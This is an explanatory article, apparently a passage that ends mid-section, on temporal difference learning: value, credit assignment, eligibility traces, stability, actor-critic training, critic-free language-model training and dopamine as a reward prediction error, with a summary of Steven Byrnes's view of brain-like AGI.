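# Temporal difference learning and how brain-like AI would learn value from reward

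## What do reward, value and credit assignment mean, and what is brain-like AI?

Temporal difference (TD) learning is a method for learning to predict future reward from experience. The learner corrects each prediction using the next one, without waiting for the final outcome. TD learning is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns what to do from a numerical signal of how well things are going, without being told the correct action. It is also the leading model of what dopamine, a chemical messenger, does in the brain. Some AI researchers, especially the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, use a variant of it to explain how a future AI built on the brain's principles would come to value some things and not others.

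### Reward, return and value

Suppose a chess program playing White gives up a pawn on move 12 to open a file towards the enemy king, and delivers mate down that file on move 40. The sacrifice won the game, but the program received no sign of this on move 12 or for a long time afterwards.

The *agent* is the program that chooses the moves. Its environment is everything outside its control, including the opponent. The *state* is the information the agent has about its situation, here the position on the board. An *action* is a legal move. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state, and it may give one move for each position or a probability for each possible move. The *reward* is a single number that the agent receives after every action. In chess, a designer would normally set it to +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw or any move before the end of the game. A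 fixed procedure (in chess, the rules of the game) computes this number without using the agent's own predictions. The reward is also called "ground-truth reward".

An agent that cared only about the next reward would have no reason to sacrifice a pawn. What it should maximise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$. The *discount factor* $\gamma$ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If only White's moves count as steps, the return from move 12 for a win on move 40 is $\gamma^{28}$. This is 1 with no discounting, about 0.75 if $\gamma$ is 0.99, and about 0.05 if $\gamma$ is 0.9, so in the last case the win hardly matters to the choice on move 12. Discounting also keeps the sum finite for an agent that runs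 indefinitely, as a robot might.

At move 12 the return is still unknown, because the opponent may reply in many ways. The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect on average from that state, if it goes on following its policy $\pi$:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1} \;\Big|\; S_t = s\right]$$

Suppose the program reached the position after the sacrifice 100 times, then won 70 games, drew 20 and lost 10. Without discounting, we would estimate the position's value at about 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. This value depends on the policy as well as the position. A beginner playing on from the same position might lose most of the games, so its value under the beginner's policy would be negative.

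Agents don't have access to the true $v_\pi$, so they learn an estimate of it. This estimate is the *value function* that guides their choices. The true values obey a relation that helps with learning. The return from now equals the next reward plus the discounted return from the next step, so the value of a state must equal the expected next reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. If Black has two equally likely replies to the sacrifice, leading to positions worth 0.9 and 0.3, the position before the reply is worth 0.6. An agent can check its estimates against this relation in the middle of a game, and TD learning consists of adjusting the estimates to reduce the mismatches.

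Reward can be low when value is high, or the reverse. The sacrifice earned zero reward but led to a position of high value. If the designer had tried to help by rewarding the program for capturing pieces, it might have learned to capture pieces even when doing so lost the game. Similarly, a painful visit to the dentist brings a bad reward now and, if all goes well, better rewards later. Value is secondary to reward because it is only a prediction of reward. The agent still chooses its actions by value, since it has to act before the outcome is known and cannot work out every possible sequence of actions to the end.

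An agent doesn't strictly need a value function. A designer could play many games with each of several fixed policies, keep the policies that won most often, vary them at random and repeat. This procedure ignores everything that happens during a game. If White left a knight open to capture on move 25 and Black failed to notice, the win would count in favour of that blunder as much as a good sacrifice in the same game.

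The *credit assignment* problem is how to divide credit for a success among the many decisions that preceded it. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described it in 1961. In *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), Agüera y Arcas points out that linking actions directly to rewards teaches an agent only the last step of a long chain. A chess program trained this way would learn to checkmate when it is one move away, but not how to reach that position.

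One part of the problem is easier in chess than elsewhere, because the board shows the complete state. The program never has to infer what situation it was in when things went well. Standard treatments of reinforcement learning mostly take the state as given and study how to use it. An animal that falls ill in the evening must also work out which of the day's events helped cause the illness, and it may have to assign credit to a concept ("the oysters") instead of a position on a board.

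### Actors, critics and models

Many reinforcement learning systems have an *actor*, which holds the policy, and a *critic*, which holds the value function. The critic learns from the rewards that follow the actor's behaviour. When an action leads to better prospects than the critic predicted, the actor becomes more likely to repeat it. In 1983, Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson applied such a design to a cart that had to keep a hinged pole upright. The only outside signal came when the pole fell or the cart ran off its track. A critic that has learned which angles and speeds tend to precede a fall can give the actor a signal at every moment between failures.

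Agüera y Arcas says that two untrained components can train each other from a random start, circular as that sounds, provided that the problem is not too hard and random moves sometimes produce a reward. Without any rewards, the critic would have nothing to learn to predict. He notes that TD learning did very well at backgammon in the early 1990s but at first failed on more complex games.

Reinforcement learning systems also differ in whether they can predict the results of their actions. A *model-free* agent learns only values or tendencies to act, through trial and error. A *model-based* agent also has a built-in or learned model of its environment, which it can use to predict the next state and reward and to test a course of action before taking it. If a commuter's usual bridge closes, a purely model-free learner has to drive to the barrier, perhaps several times, before the value of that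 route falls, while a model-based learner who hears about the closure can plan a detour before leaving home.

The two kinds of learning are easy to combine. A chess program may use the rules as a model to look a few moves ahead, then use a critic, trained by trial and error, to estimate how good the resulting position is. A learned model that covers an agent and its whole surroundings is called a *world-model*.

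### From conditioning to temporal differences

TD learning grew partly out of the study of animals. In Pavlovian conditioning, an experimenter repeatedly presents a neutral stimulus, such as a tone, before an event that matters to the animal, such as food or a puff of air to the eye. Eventually the animal responds to the tone alone. An effect called blocking is evidence that this learning requires more than pairing. If the animal first learns that the tone predicts the event, and the experimenter then presents the tone and a light together before the same event, the animal learns little or nothing about the light.

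In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained blocking with a rule on which animals learn only when they are surprised. Each stimulus $X$ has an associative strength $V_X$, and after a trial in which $X$ appeared this strength changes by

$$\Delta V_X = \alpha\,(R - V_{\text{total}})$$

where $R$ is the size of the event (it need not be a reward), $V_{\text{total}}$ is the summed strength of all the stimuli present on that trial, and $\alpha$ is a learning rate. With $R = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.3$, the tone's strength goes from 0 to 0.3, then 0.51, then about 0.66, and levels off near 1. When the light joins in, the total is already 1, the error is zero, and the light gains nothing. If tone and light start out together from zero, each gains 0.3 on the first trial and 0.12 on the second, and they end with 0.5 apiece.

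The rule treats a whole trial as a single moment, so it ignores the order of events within the trial and the intervals between them. Real conditioning depends heavily on both. The neutral stimulus usually has to begin before the event, and the length of the gap between them affects how fast the animal learns.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule also fails when one predictor leads to another. Pavlov described an experiment in which a dog had learned to salivate at a metronome that predicted food. His assistant then showed the dog a black square followed by the metronome, with no food. Within ten trials the dog salivated at the square. These trials have $R = 0$ and a total strength near 1, so under the rule the error is about −1 and the square should acquire a *negative* strength. The dog had learned from a change in its own expectations, which the rule cannot represent because it compares expectations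 only with the final event.

In the early 1980s Sutton, then a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and Barto published a model of conditioning in which learning depends on changes between successive predictions. When the metronome starts, the prediction of food rises, and that rise can train the response to the square. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, then presented the idea as a general method of prediction. The method assigned credit using the difference between one prediction and the next, whereas conventional methods used the difference between a prediction and the actual outcome.

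Earlier versions of the idea appeared in Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s, John Holland's "bucket brigade" algorithm, and a rule Ian Witten published in 1977. Sutton thought these methods were poorly understood. He proved that they converge and are optimal in special cases, and he claimed that for most real-world prediction problems they predict more accurately than conventional methods while needing less memory and less peak computation. Barto and colleagues (1990) treated the model of conditioning as a computational method for engineering problems. The computational work also became relevant to neuroscience in the 1990s, when neuroscientists noticed how closely the firing of dopamine neurons resembled Sutton's error signal.

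### Brain-like AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for AI that could do the whole range of intellectual work people do. Byrnes's online series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, first published in 2022 and revised several times since, defines *brain-like* AGI as a hypothetical AGI that uses principles of learning and cognition similar to those of the human brain. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, which announces the 2026 revision, he describes the brain's algorithm as a variation on model-based reinforcement learning that has an actor and a critic as well as a world-model, and that nobody has yet invented.

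Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems by whether they learn from scratch, meaning that their outputs are useless early in life and become useful only through experience. The *Learning Subsystem* learns from scratch. It includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and by his estimate makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. The *Steering Subsystem*, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, does not learn from scratch. It holds innate reactions, such as goosebumps in the cold, and sends the Learning Subsystem training signals, including reward. *Two subsystems*, the third post of the series, uses this division to explain how a squirrel and a human with roughly similar learning algorithms end up so different. In an example Byrnes calls oversimplified, the squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts, and the human's might reward high social status.

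Byrnes argues in the same post that each subsystem needs its own senses. A mouse runs from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird. Its visual cortex may well learn to recognise such shapes, but because the cortex learns from scratch, the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will do so. It therefore cannot wire those neurons to the muscles for running, and the innate reaction depends on a separate visual system in the brainstem. This makes it harder to explain how reward can involve learned concepts such as debt, popularity and soy sauce. The Steering Subsystem has no direct access to these concepts, yet people plainly want to be popular and out of debt. To explain this, Byrnes proposes learned predictors called Thought Assessors, one of which estimates how good or bad the current thought is.

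Byrnes also claims that all human desires, including compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from the innate reward function. One of his arguments is that if MuZero, a game-playing program that learns a model and plans with it, always received zero reward, it would make random moves forever and never start fighting for justice. This is persuasive about MuZero, but it applies to people only if the cortex also starts without preferences of its own, which is disputed. Byrnes thinks computational neuroscientists such as Randall O'Reilly would probably endorse most of his learning-from-scratch hypothesis, while most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, would probably reject it.

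A researcher who proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specialised training signals into the brain writes in an Asterisk essay that neuroscience supports Byrnes's theory, though it is "far from validated in its details". Part of the support comes from a 2023 study of the mouse brain, in which Fei Chen and colleagues found a disproportionate share of the distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if evolution had put its detailed instructions in those regions, but a count of cell types cannot show that the cortex begins life without useful innate content.

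The two-part picture implies that a brain-like AGI would have a slot in its source code for the reward function, and the programmers could put anything they liked in it. The AGI would have human social instincts only if someone had worked out how they function and programmed them in. Byrnes expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, but says it might take more or less time.

None of this describes today's language models. Byrnes regards them as a profoundly different class of algorithm, and judges that their abilities come overwhelmingly from imitating human text. The contrast is not absolute, because developers also train language models with reinforcement learning, which gives them rewards of a kind. The essay in Asterisk adds that a brain keeps updating its world-model throughout life, while no current AI learns in that fully continuous way. Many AI researchers think that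 a large enough language model will not need to. The essay concedes that if they are right, Byrnes's model of the brain has little relevance to AI safety.

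## How does temporal difference learning pass credit back from a reward?

### The update rule

TD(0), the simplest form of TD learning, keeps a table with one estimated value $V(s)$ for each state. Each time the agent moves from a state $s$ to the next state $s'$ and receives a reward $r$ on the way, it computes the *TD error* $\delta$ (delta) and corrects the old estimate by a fraction of that error:

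$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta$$

$V(s)$ is the agent's prediction, before the move, of all the discounted reward still to come. The sum $r + \gamma V(s')$ estimates the same quantity one step later, when the agent has collected one reward and knows where it has landed. A positive $\delta$ means that the total now looks better than the agent predicted, and a negative $\delta$ means that it looks worse. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets what fraction of the way the old estimate moves toward the new one, so $\alpha = 0.1$ moves it a tenth of the way and $\alpha = 1$ replaces it entirely.

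The reward $r$ is the only observed term in this rule. The other two are the agent's own predictions, and correcting one prediction with a later one is called *bootstrapping*. Suppose an agent predicts a return of 1 from every state before the end of a three-step task that never gives any reward. On the first two steps, the reward is 0 and the successive predictions agree, so with no discounting the error is zero and the agent learns nothing. The last step leads to the end state, which has value 0 by definition because no reward can follow it, so the error on that step is −1. A TD error of zero means that neighbouring predictions are consistent with each other and with the reward between them, which can be true even when all the predictions are wrong.

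The rule also assumes that the agent has identified $s$ and $s'$ correctly, and it has no term that would detect a misidentified state.

### A reward at the end of a chain

Suppose an agent always passes through states A, B and C in that order and then stops. It receives a reward of 1 on leaving C and nothing before that. Let $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 1$, with all values starting at 0. The agent updates each state's value as it leaves that state.

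In the first episode, the moves from A to B and from B to C produce no error, because every prediction is 0 and no reward arrives. On leaving C, the error is $1 + 0 - 0 = 1$, so $V(C)$ rises to 0.5. In the second episode, the move from A to B again produces no error. The move from B to C produces an error of $0 + 0.5 - 0 = 0.5$, so $V(B)$ rises to 0.25, although the agent received no reward on that step. Leaving C produces an error of $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, which raises $V(C)$ to 0.75. In the third episode, the move from A to B produces an error of 0.25, so $V(A)$ rises for the first time.

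| After episode | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | 0.6875 | 0.9375 |
| 10 | 0.945 | 0.989 | 0.999 |

Credit for the reward moves back one state per episode. The agent updates A's value from B's, B's from C's, and only C's directly from the reward. In a chain of a hundred states, the first state's value would not rise until the hundredth episode.

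Sutton recognised this slowness in 1988 and pointed out that the agent can learn faster by storing the whole sequence and updating it in reverse order. The first episode alone then gives C a value of 0.5, B 0.25 and A 0.125. However, the agent must remember the episode and wait for it to end, and temporal difference learning was attractive partly because it avoided both.

Now suppose that all three values have reached 1 after many runs, and that the reward fails to arrive on the next run. The first two moves produce no error. On leaving C the error is $0 + 0 - 1 = -1$, and $V(C)$ falls to 0.5. The loss then moves backwards just as the gain did, lowering the values of earlier states in later episodes even if the reward returns at once. In the next episode the move from B to C gives an error of −0.5, and $V(B)$ falls to 0.75 while $V(C)$ starts to recover. $V(A)$ stays at 1 until the episode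 after that, when it falls to 0.875.

The same arithmetic applies to Pavlov's dog and the black square. If the metronome's value is 1 and the square's is 0, the error when the metronome starts is $0 + 1 - 0 = 1$, so the square gains value. When no food comes, the metronome loses value, so the model implies that the effect should fade if the experimenter keeps withholding the food.

### Waiting for the outcome

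The obvious alternative is to wait until the episode is over and compare each prediction with the return that actually followed. Methods of this kind go by the name *Monte Carlo*, and their update uses the return $G_t$ in place of the agent's next prediction:

$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,[\,G_t - V(S_t)\,]$$

On the three-state chain this works better than TD(0). The return from every state is 1, so all three values rise to 0.5 after one episode, 0.75 after two, and 0.875 after three. If every environment were this predictable, bootstrapping would have little advantage except saving memory.

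*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, illustrates the difference with a drive home from work. The driver leaves the office expecting the journey to take 30 minutes. It is raining when she reaches her car, so she raises her estimate of the total to 40. She gets off the highway in good time and lowers it to 35. Then she gets stuck behind a slow truck on a narrow road and raises it to 40 again, then to 43 as she turns into her street. She arrives after 43 minutes.

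A Monte Carlo learner compares every one of these estimates with 43 minutes, which gives errors of +13, +3, +8, +3 and 0. A TD learner compares each estimate with the one after it, which gives errors of +10, −5, +5, +3 and 0. Monte Carlo raises the 40-minute prediction made at the car because the whole trip took longer than that, while TD lowers it because the highway went better than the rain had suggested. The delay behind the truck was probably bad luck. On this one trip, it adds to the Monte Carlo error for every earlier stage, but it adds to the TD error mostly for the stage just before the driver met the truck.

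TD learning can also start before the episode ends. If the driver is stuck in a jam 25 minutes after leaving and expects to need 25 more, she already has good reason to think her 30-minute estimate was too low. A Monte Carlo learner cannot use that information until the drive is over. This delay matters a great deal when episodes are long, and some tasks never end.

TD can be more accurate than Monte Carlo learning, even though it replaces a real outcome with a guess. Sutton illustrated this with a board game. Suppose you know from long experience that a certain position leads to a loss 90% of the time. In one game, you reach a position you have never seen before, move from there to the bad position, and then win by luck. Monte Carlo learning would credit the new position with a win. TD learning would mark it as bad, which the evidence supports, because the estimate for the known position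 is based on many games rather than one.

The textbook illustrates the same point with a small numerical example. A learner observes eight episodes. In one, state A leads to state B with no reward, and the episode ends with no reward. The other seven start in B, and six of them end with a reward of 1 and one with no reward. The obvious estimate for the value of B is 3/4, but there are two reasonable estimates for A. Monte Carlo learning gives 0, because the learner has seen A only once and the return was 0. TD learning settles on 3/4 if we present the data to it repeatedly, because A has always led to B.

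Monte Carlo's answer fits the existing data perfectly, but TD's should fit future data better if what happens after B doesn't depend on how the agent got there. Sutton and Barto explain that, in general, repeated Monte Carlo updates find the values with the smallest squared error on the observed returns, while repeated TD(0) updates find the values that would be exactly right if the observed frequencies of transitions and rewards were the true ones. TD(0) does this without building a model of those transitions.

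In Sutton's game, suppose the bad position usually leads to a loss but always leads to a win when the new position came before it. TD learning would then do no better than Monte Carlo, and might do worse, because it treats the bad position as one state when accurate prediction requires two. Sutton called this an odd case and thought the order of states would help more often than it misled. That depends on how well the agent's states capture what matters for prediction, which is easy to guarantee in a board game and much harder elsewhere.

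### Eligibility traces

The driver's figures contain a clue to combining the two methods. Her TD errors were +10, −5, +5, +3 and 0, and they add up to +13, which is the whole Monte Carlo error for the prediction she made at the office. This is no accident. If the values stay fixed during an episode, the gap between a prediction and the eventual return always equals the discounted sum of the TD errors from that point on:

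$$G_t - V(S_t) = \delta_t + \gamma\,\delta_{t+1} + \gamma^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

An agent can therefore reproduce Monte Carlo learning piece by piece. Whenever a TD error occurs, it applies that error to all the states it has recently passed through as well as to the latest one. To do this it needs a record of which states those were. The record is the *eligibility trace*, a number $e(s)$ attached to each state, which jumps when the agent visits the state and then fades. Sutton's general method, TD($\lambda$), performs three operations on every step:

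1. Multiply every trace by $\gamma\lambda$, where $\lambda$ (lambda) is a number from 0 to 1.
2. Add 1 to the trace of the current state.
3. After the next move, compute $\delta$ as before, and for *every* state set $V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta\,e(s)$.

On the first run through the chain with $\lambda = 1$ and the other settings unchanged, the traces do not fade, so all three are at 1 when the agent leaves C. The error of 1 therefore raises the value of every state to 0.5. A second episode raises them all to 0.75, again as in Monte Carlo learning. With $\lambda = 0$, only the current state has a trace, and the method is TD(0). With $\lambda = 0.5$, the traces at the end are 1 for C, 0.5 for B and 0.25 for A, so after one episode their values are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125.

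We can also describe TD($\lambda$) by looking forward from each state. The agent could update a prediction towards the next reward plus the value of the next state, or towards the next two rewards plus the value of the state after that, and so on up to the complete return. TD($\lambda$) approximates an update towards a weighted average of all these targets, in which the $n$-step target has weight $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{n-1}$ and the complete return has the remaining weight. For state A in the first episode, with $\lambda = 0.5$, the one-step and two-step targets are both 0 and have weights 0.5 and 0.25. The complete return is 1 and has the remaining weight of 0.25. The weighted average is therefore 0.25, and moving halfway towards it gives A a value of 0.125, the same value that the traces gave.

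The trace version keeps one fading number per state, so it doesn't have to look into the future or store the episode. Sutton proved that TD(1) makes the same weight changes as the conventional rule, which waits for the outcome, when predictions are a weighted sum of features and changes are applied at the end of each sequence. He estimated that if the longest sequence has $M$ steps, TD(1) will often need only about $1/M$ of the memory and processing speed that the conventional rule needs. In brains, physical marks on recently active synapses might serve as these traces.

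### Bias and variance

The choice of $\lambda$ balances two kinds of error, *bias* and *variance*. A Monte Carlo target is the true return, so it is unbiased, meaning correct on average. But it has high variance, because it includes the effects of every random event up to the end of the episode. A TD(0) target depends on only one random step, so it varies much less, but it is biased as long as the next state's value estimate is wrong.

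If a win in Sutton's board game scores 1 and a loss scores 0, the bad position is worth 0.1, and the result of a single game from there has a standard deviation of 0.3. After ten games through the new position, a Monte Carlo average would typically be off by about 0.09. If the agent already has the right value for the bad position, TD learning doesn't have this noise, because the target is 0.1 every time. If the agent wrongly values the bad position at 0.3, TD learning will move its estimate for the new position towards 0.3, and more games will not help until the estimate for the bad position improves.

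Sutton tested TD($\lambda$) on random walks over five states in a row. Each walk began in the middle, moved left or right with equal probability, and ended off one edge or the other. The learner had to predict the chance of ending on the right. Sutton made 100 training sets of ten walks each. When he presented each set repeatedly until the predictions stopped changing, $\lambda = 0$ gave the smallest error. When he presented each set only once, an intermediate value near 0.3 worked best, because TD(0) passes information back too slowly to make full use of a single pass. Setting $\lambda = 1$, which means waiting for the outcome, gave the largest error in both experiments.

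Sutton and Barto found the same pattern on a walk over 19 states, where intermediate values of $\lambda$ did best. These are toy problems, chosen partly because anyone can calculate the right answers, and the results don't establish a general rule. In their textbook, Sutton and Barto write that nobody had proved that either method learns faster in general, and that it was not even clear how to state the question. They judge from practice that TD methods usually converge faster when outcomes are random.

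### When the estimates settle and when they grow without limit

A TD learner learns mostly from its own predictions, so it isn't obvious that those predictions will end up close to the correct values. According to Sutton, no one had proved that any TD method was stable before 1988. He proved that, with a small enough learning rate, the average prediction of TD(0) approaches the correct one on tasks that always end.

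The standard result today is that TD(0) converges to the true values with probability 1 if three conditions hold. The policy must be fixed, so that the true values don't change. The agent must store a separate value for each state in a table and keep visiting every state. The learning rate must shrink slowly enough that its values add up to infinity, which lets the agent correct any bad starting estimates, but fast enough that their squares add up to a finite number, which makes the noise die away. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meets both requirements. With a small constant learning rate, the estimates are right on average but keep changing with the latest episodes.

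In the chain, the value of C depends only on the reward, so it settles first. That gives B a stable target, so B's value settles next, and then A's. When states form a loop, there is no last state to start from, but the values still settle because a discount factor below 1 shrinks any error each time it passes around the loop.

A table of values is impractical for chess or for life, because the agent will rarely meet exactly the same state twice. It needs a *function approximator*, a formula with adjustable weights that gives similar values to similar states. This is now usually a neural network. The simplest kind is linear, where each state has a list of features and its value is their weighted sum. TD learning with linear features still converges if the agent learns while following the policy it is evaluating, but it may not reach the best weights available. According to Sutton and Barto,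 in tasks that continue indefinitely, the mean squared error of TD(0) is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the smallest error possible with those features, which is a factor of 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. For TD($\lambda$) the factor is $(1-\gamma\lambda)/(1-\gamma)$, which for the same $\gamma$ is about 11 when $\lambda = 0.9$ and falls to 1 for Monte Carlo learning ($\lambda = 1$). These are worst cases, and in practice $\lambda = 1$ often performs worst despite having the best bound.

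Matters get worse when the agent also learns *off-policy*, meaning that it estimates values for one policy from experience that a different policy produced. The textbook's smallest example has two states and a single weight $w$. The formula gives the first state the value $w$ and the second state $2w$. The first leads to the second, and no reward ever occurs, so the right answer is $w = 0$. On that one move the TD error is $2\gamma w - w$, and the update is

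$$w \leftarrow w\,[\,1 + \alpha(2\gamma - 1)\,]$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, each update multiplies $w$ by 1.098. Starting from $w = 1$, it passes 100 after 50 updates and keeps growing. Each update raises the first state's value towards the second's, but it also raises the second's because they share the weight, so the gap between them widens. A smaller learning rate slows the growth but doesn't stop it.

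If the agent learned from complete episodes under its own policy, it would also update the second state each time it left that state. If the episode ends there with no reward, the error on leaving is $-2w$. The second state's feature is 2, so this update multiplies $w$ by 0.6. Together the two updates shrink $w$ by about a third per episode, and it goes to zero as it should. Off-policy data can contain the first move many times without the second, so nothing corrects the inflated prediction.

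The two-state example is not a complete task, but in the 1990s Leemon Baird produced one that is, with seven states, eight weights and no rewards. The weights can represent the correct values exactly, and in many different ways, yet TD(0) makes them grow without bound at any positive learning rate. They diverge even when a planner with a perfect model of the task replaces random samples with exact averages, so the cause is neither sampling noise nor ignorance of the environment.

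Sutton and Barto call function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy training the "deadly triad" because combining all three can make learning unstable. An agent can avoid this instability by using only two of them, but each is hard to give up. Without function approximation, the agent cannot handle large problems, and without bootstrapping, it learns more slowly and needs more memory. Off-policy learning seems the easiest to drop, but an agent needs it to learn many predictions at once from one stream of experience, as people and animals seem to do. They learn to predict, for example, how long a walk will take and whether a jump will succeed. Each prediction assumes its own course of action, and the agent can follow only one at a time.

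The triad can make learning diverge, but it doesn't always. The 2018 textbook reports no known case of Q-learning, a popular off-policy method, diverging while the agent's behaviour stayed close to the policy it was learning about, though no theory ruled this out at the time. The textbook also describes modified TD methods that remain stable off-policy but need roughly twice the computation.

### How the critic trains the actor

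So far the agent has only predicted. To improve its behaviour it can use the same TD error a second time. In an actor-critic system the critic computes $\delta$ after each action and corrects its own value estimate. The actor then uses $\delta$ to change its policy $\pi$, whose adjustable numbers we can write as $\theta$ (theta):

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha_\theta\,\delta\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi(a \mid s, \theta)$$

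The last factor is the direction in which to change $\theta$ so as to make the chosen action $a$ more probable. A positive error moves the policy in that direction and a negative error moves it the opposite way. The factor $\alpha_\theta$ is the actor's own learning rate. (With discounting, the version for tasks that end also multiplies the step by $\gamma^t$.)

After two episodes in the chain, B has a value of 0.25 and C has a value of 0.75. The agent can now choose at B between going on to C and stepping into a dead end that gives no reward. The actor holds a preference for each action, starting at 0, and converts preferences into probabilities with the usual exponential formula, so each action has a probability of 0.5. With $\alpha_\theta = 1$, if the agent goes to C, the error is $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$. The preference for C rises by 0.25, the other falls by 0.25, and the probability of choosing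 C next time is about 0.62. If the agent tries the dead end instead, the error is $0 - 0.25 = -0.25$, and the probability of C rises to about 0.56. The agent receives no reward on either step, so the actor can learn which choice is better from the critic's predictions alone.

The actor also inherits the critic's errors. If the critic overestimates the value of C, the actor will learn to go there, and only the rewards that follow can correct the critic. For this reason the textbook reserves the word "critic" for a value function that bootstraps. A designer can instead train the actor on complete returns and use a value function only as a *baseline*, a typical level to subtract from each return. A baseline reduces noise without adding bias, but learning is still slower than with a critic and has to wait until the episode ends.

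### Critics in current AI training

Both arrangements are in use. In modern systems the actor and the critic are usually neural networks, as Agüera y Arcas notes. *Distributional* reinforcement learning replaces the critic's single prediction with many. *Depression as a disorder of distributional coding* (Botvinick, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a modification of TD learning that AI researchers have explored widely. Parallel channels each learn their own value, with one learning rate for positive errors and another for negative ones. Suppose a state gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. A channel that learns three times as fast from positive errors as from negative ones settles around 0.75, one with the opposite bias settles around 0.25, and one with equal rates settles around 0.5. Together the channels represent the range of likely returns, which a single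 average of 0.5 would hide.

Large language models can now be trained without a critic. Proximal policy optimisation, which OpenAI introduced in 2017 and later used to train models to follow instructions, normally trains a value network (the critic) beside the policy and combines its TD errors with a fading weight much like $\lambda$. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, without a critic. Its method samples a group of answers to the same question from the model, scores each finished answer, and favours those that score above the group's average. This is Monte Carlo learning with a baseline, and it gives every step of an answer the same credit, whether the step was good or bad. Leading developers publish few details of their current training methods, so it is hard to say how many still use critics.

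Dropping the critic is practical when an episode is short, ends with a clear score, and can restart from the same point any number of times. An animal, or an agent acting in the world over months, has none of these advantages.

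## Does dopamine in the brain carry a temporal difference error?

Most of the brain's dopamine neurons lie in two neighbouring parts of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area (VTA) and the substantia nigra. Their fibres reach much of the forebrain and are densest in the striatum, a deep structure that helps to select actions. These neurons fire slowly, about 3 to 5 times a second, until an event that matters to the animal causes a short burst or pause. According to the TD account, the bursts and pauses signal the TD error, which neuroscientists call the *reward prediction error*, and the cells that receive the dopamine use it to correct the animal's predictions.

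### Bursts, pauses and the move to the cue

The account took its standard form in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), in which Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared recordings from monkeys' dopamine neurons with the TD algorithm. The neurons fired a burst when juice arrived without warning. Once a cue had regularly preceded the juice, they fired at the cue and no longer responded to the juice. If no juice followed the cue, their firing dropped at about the time it was due.

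The TD error follows the same pattern. If the juice is worth 1 and there is no discounting, the trained cue also has a value of 1. The monkey cannot tell when the next cue will come, so its prediction just before it is close to 0, and the error at the cue is about +1. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and when it doesn't arrive, the error is −1. The Rescorla-Wagner rule computes a single error per trial, at the outcome, so it can explain why the response to the juice disappears but not why a burst appears at the cue.

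*Updating dopamine reward signals* (Schultz, 2013) reports that 75 to 80% of midbrain dopamine neurons respond to an unpredicted reward. The response starts within a tenth of a second and lasts less than two tenths. Between 60 and 75% of the neurons respond in a similar way to cues that predict reward. A burst can triple the firing rate, but a pause can only lower it from 3 to 5 impulses a second to zero. This limit might make the neurons poor at signalling negative errors, but Schultz replies that the length of the pause varies with the size of the error and that nearly all the neurons pause together.

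A cue followed by one reward is a weak test of TD learning, because the sum of future rewards has only one term. Schultz describes a multistep task for monkeys in which reward became more likely towards the end of the sequence. In such a task, the discounted sum of future rewards can peak in the middle. For example, with hypothetical expected rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 at three successive steps and a discount factor of 0.7, the sums are 0.94, 1.06 and 0.8. The TD error at each step is the difference between this sum and what the monkey expected from earlier stimuli. The dopamine responses closely matched the pattern of TD errors across the steps, whereas a signal about the next reward alone would have risen until the end. In 2013 Schultz considered this the most complete match with the TD model reported so far.

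Dopamine responses also depend on what a reward is worth to the animal at the time. In *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016) let eight rats eat food pellets or drink sugar solution freely for an hour, then recorded dopamine while the rats pressed levers for both. On a few trials, the rats got the reward that belonged to the other lever. Their dopamine rose when this unexpected reward was the one they hadn't just filled up on. Dopamine responses to the cues also changed within the first fifth of the session, and returned to the earlier pattern on the first trial when the rats were hungry again. A learner that stored only one value per lever would need new experience to switch back, so the rats must have stored values that depend on hunger as well as on the lever.

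Schultz gives other cases in which the neurons' predictions went beyond direct experience. Some monkeys had learned that the rewarded and unrewarded stimuli sometimes swapped roles. After one trial following a swap, the dopamine response to the newly rewarded stimulus had already reversed, although the monkey had not yet seen reward follow it. In another task, monkeys reported whether they had seen a faint stimulus, and the neurons responded to it only when the monkey reported seeing it. The prediction in the TD formula therefore seems to depend on what state the animal believes it is in, and partly on a learned model. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* (Qü, Tai and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar view from dopamine release in the striatum.

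### Switching the neurons on and off

Recordings alone cannot show that dopamine causes learning. To test whether it does, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues (2013) used optogenetics, in which researchers genetically modify chosen neurons so that light turns them on or off.

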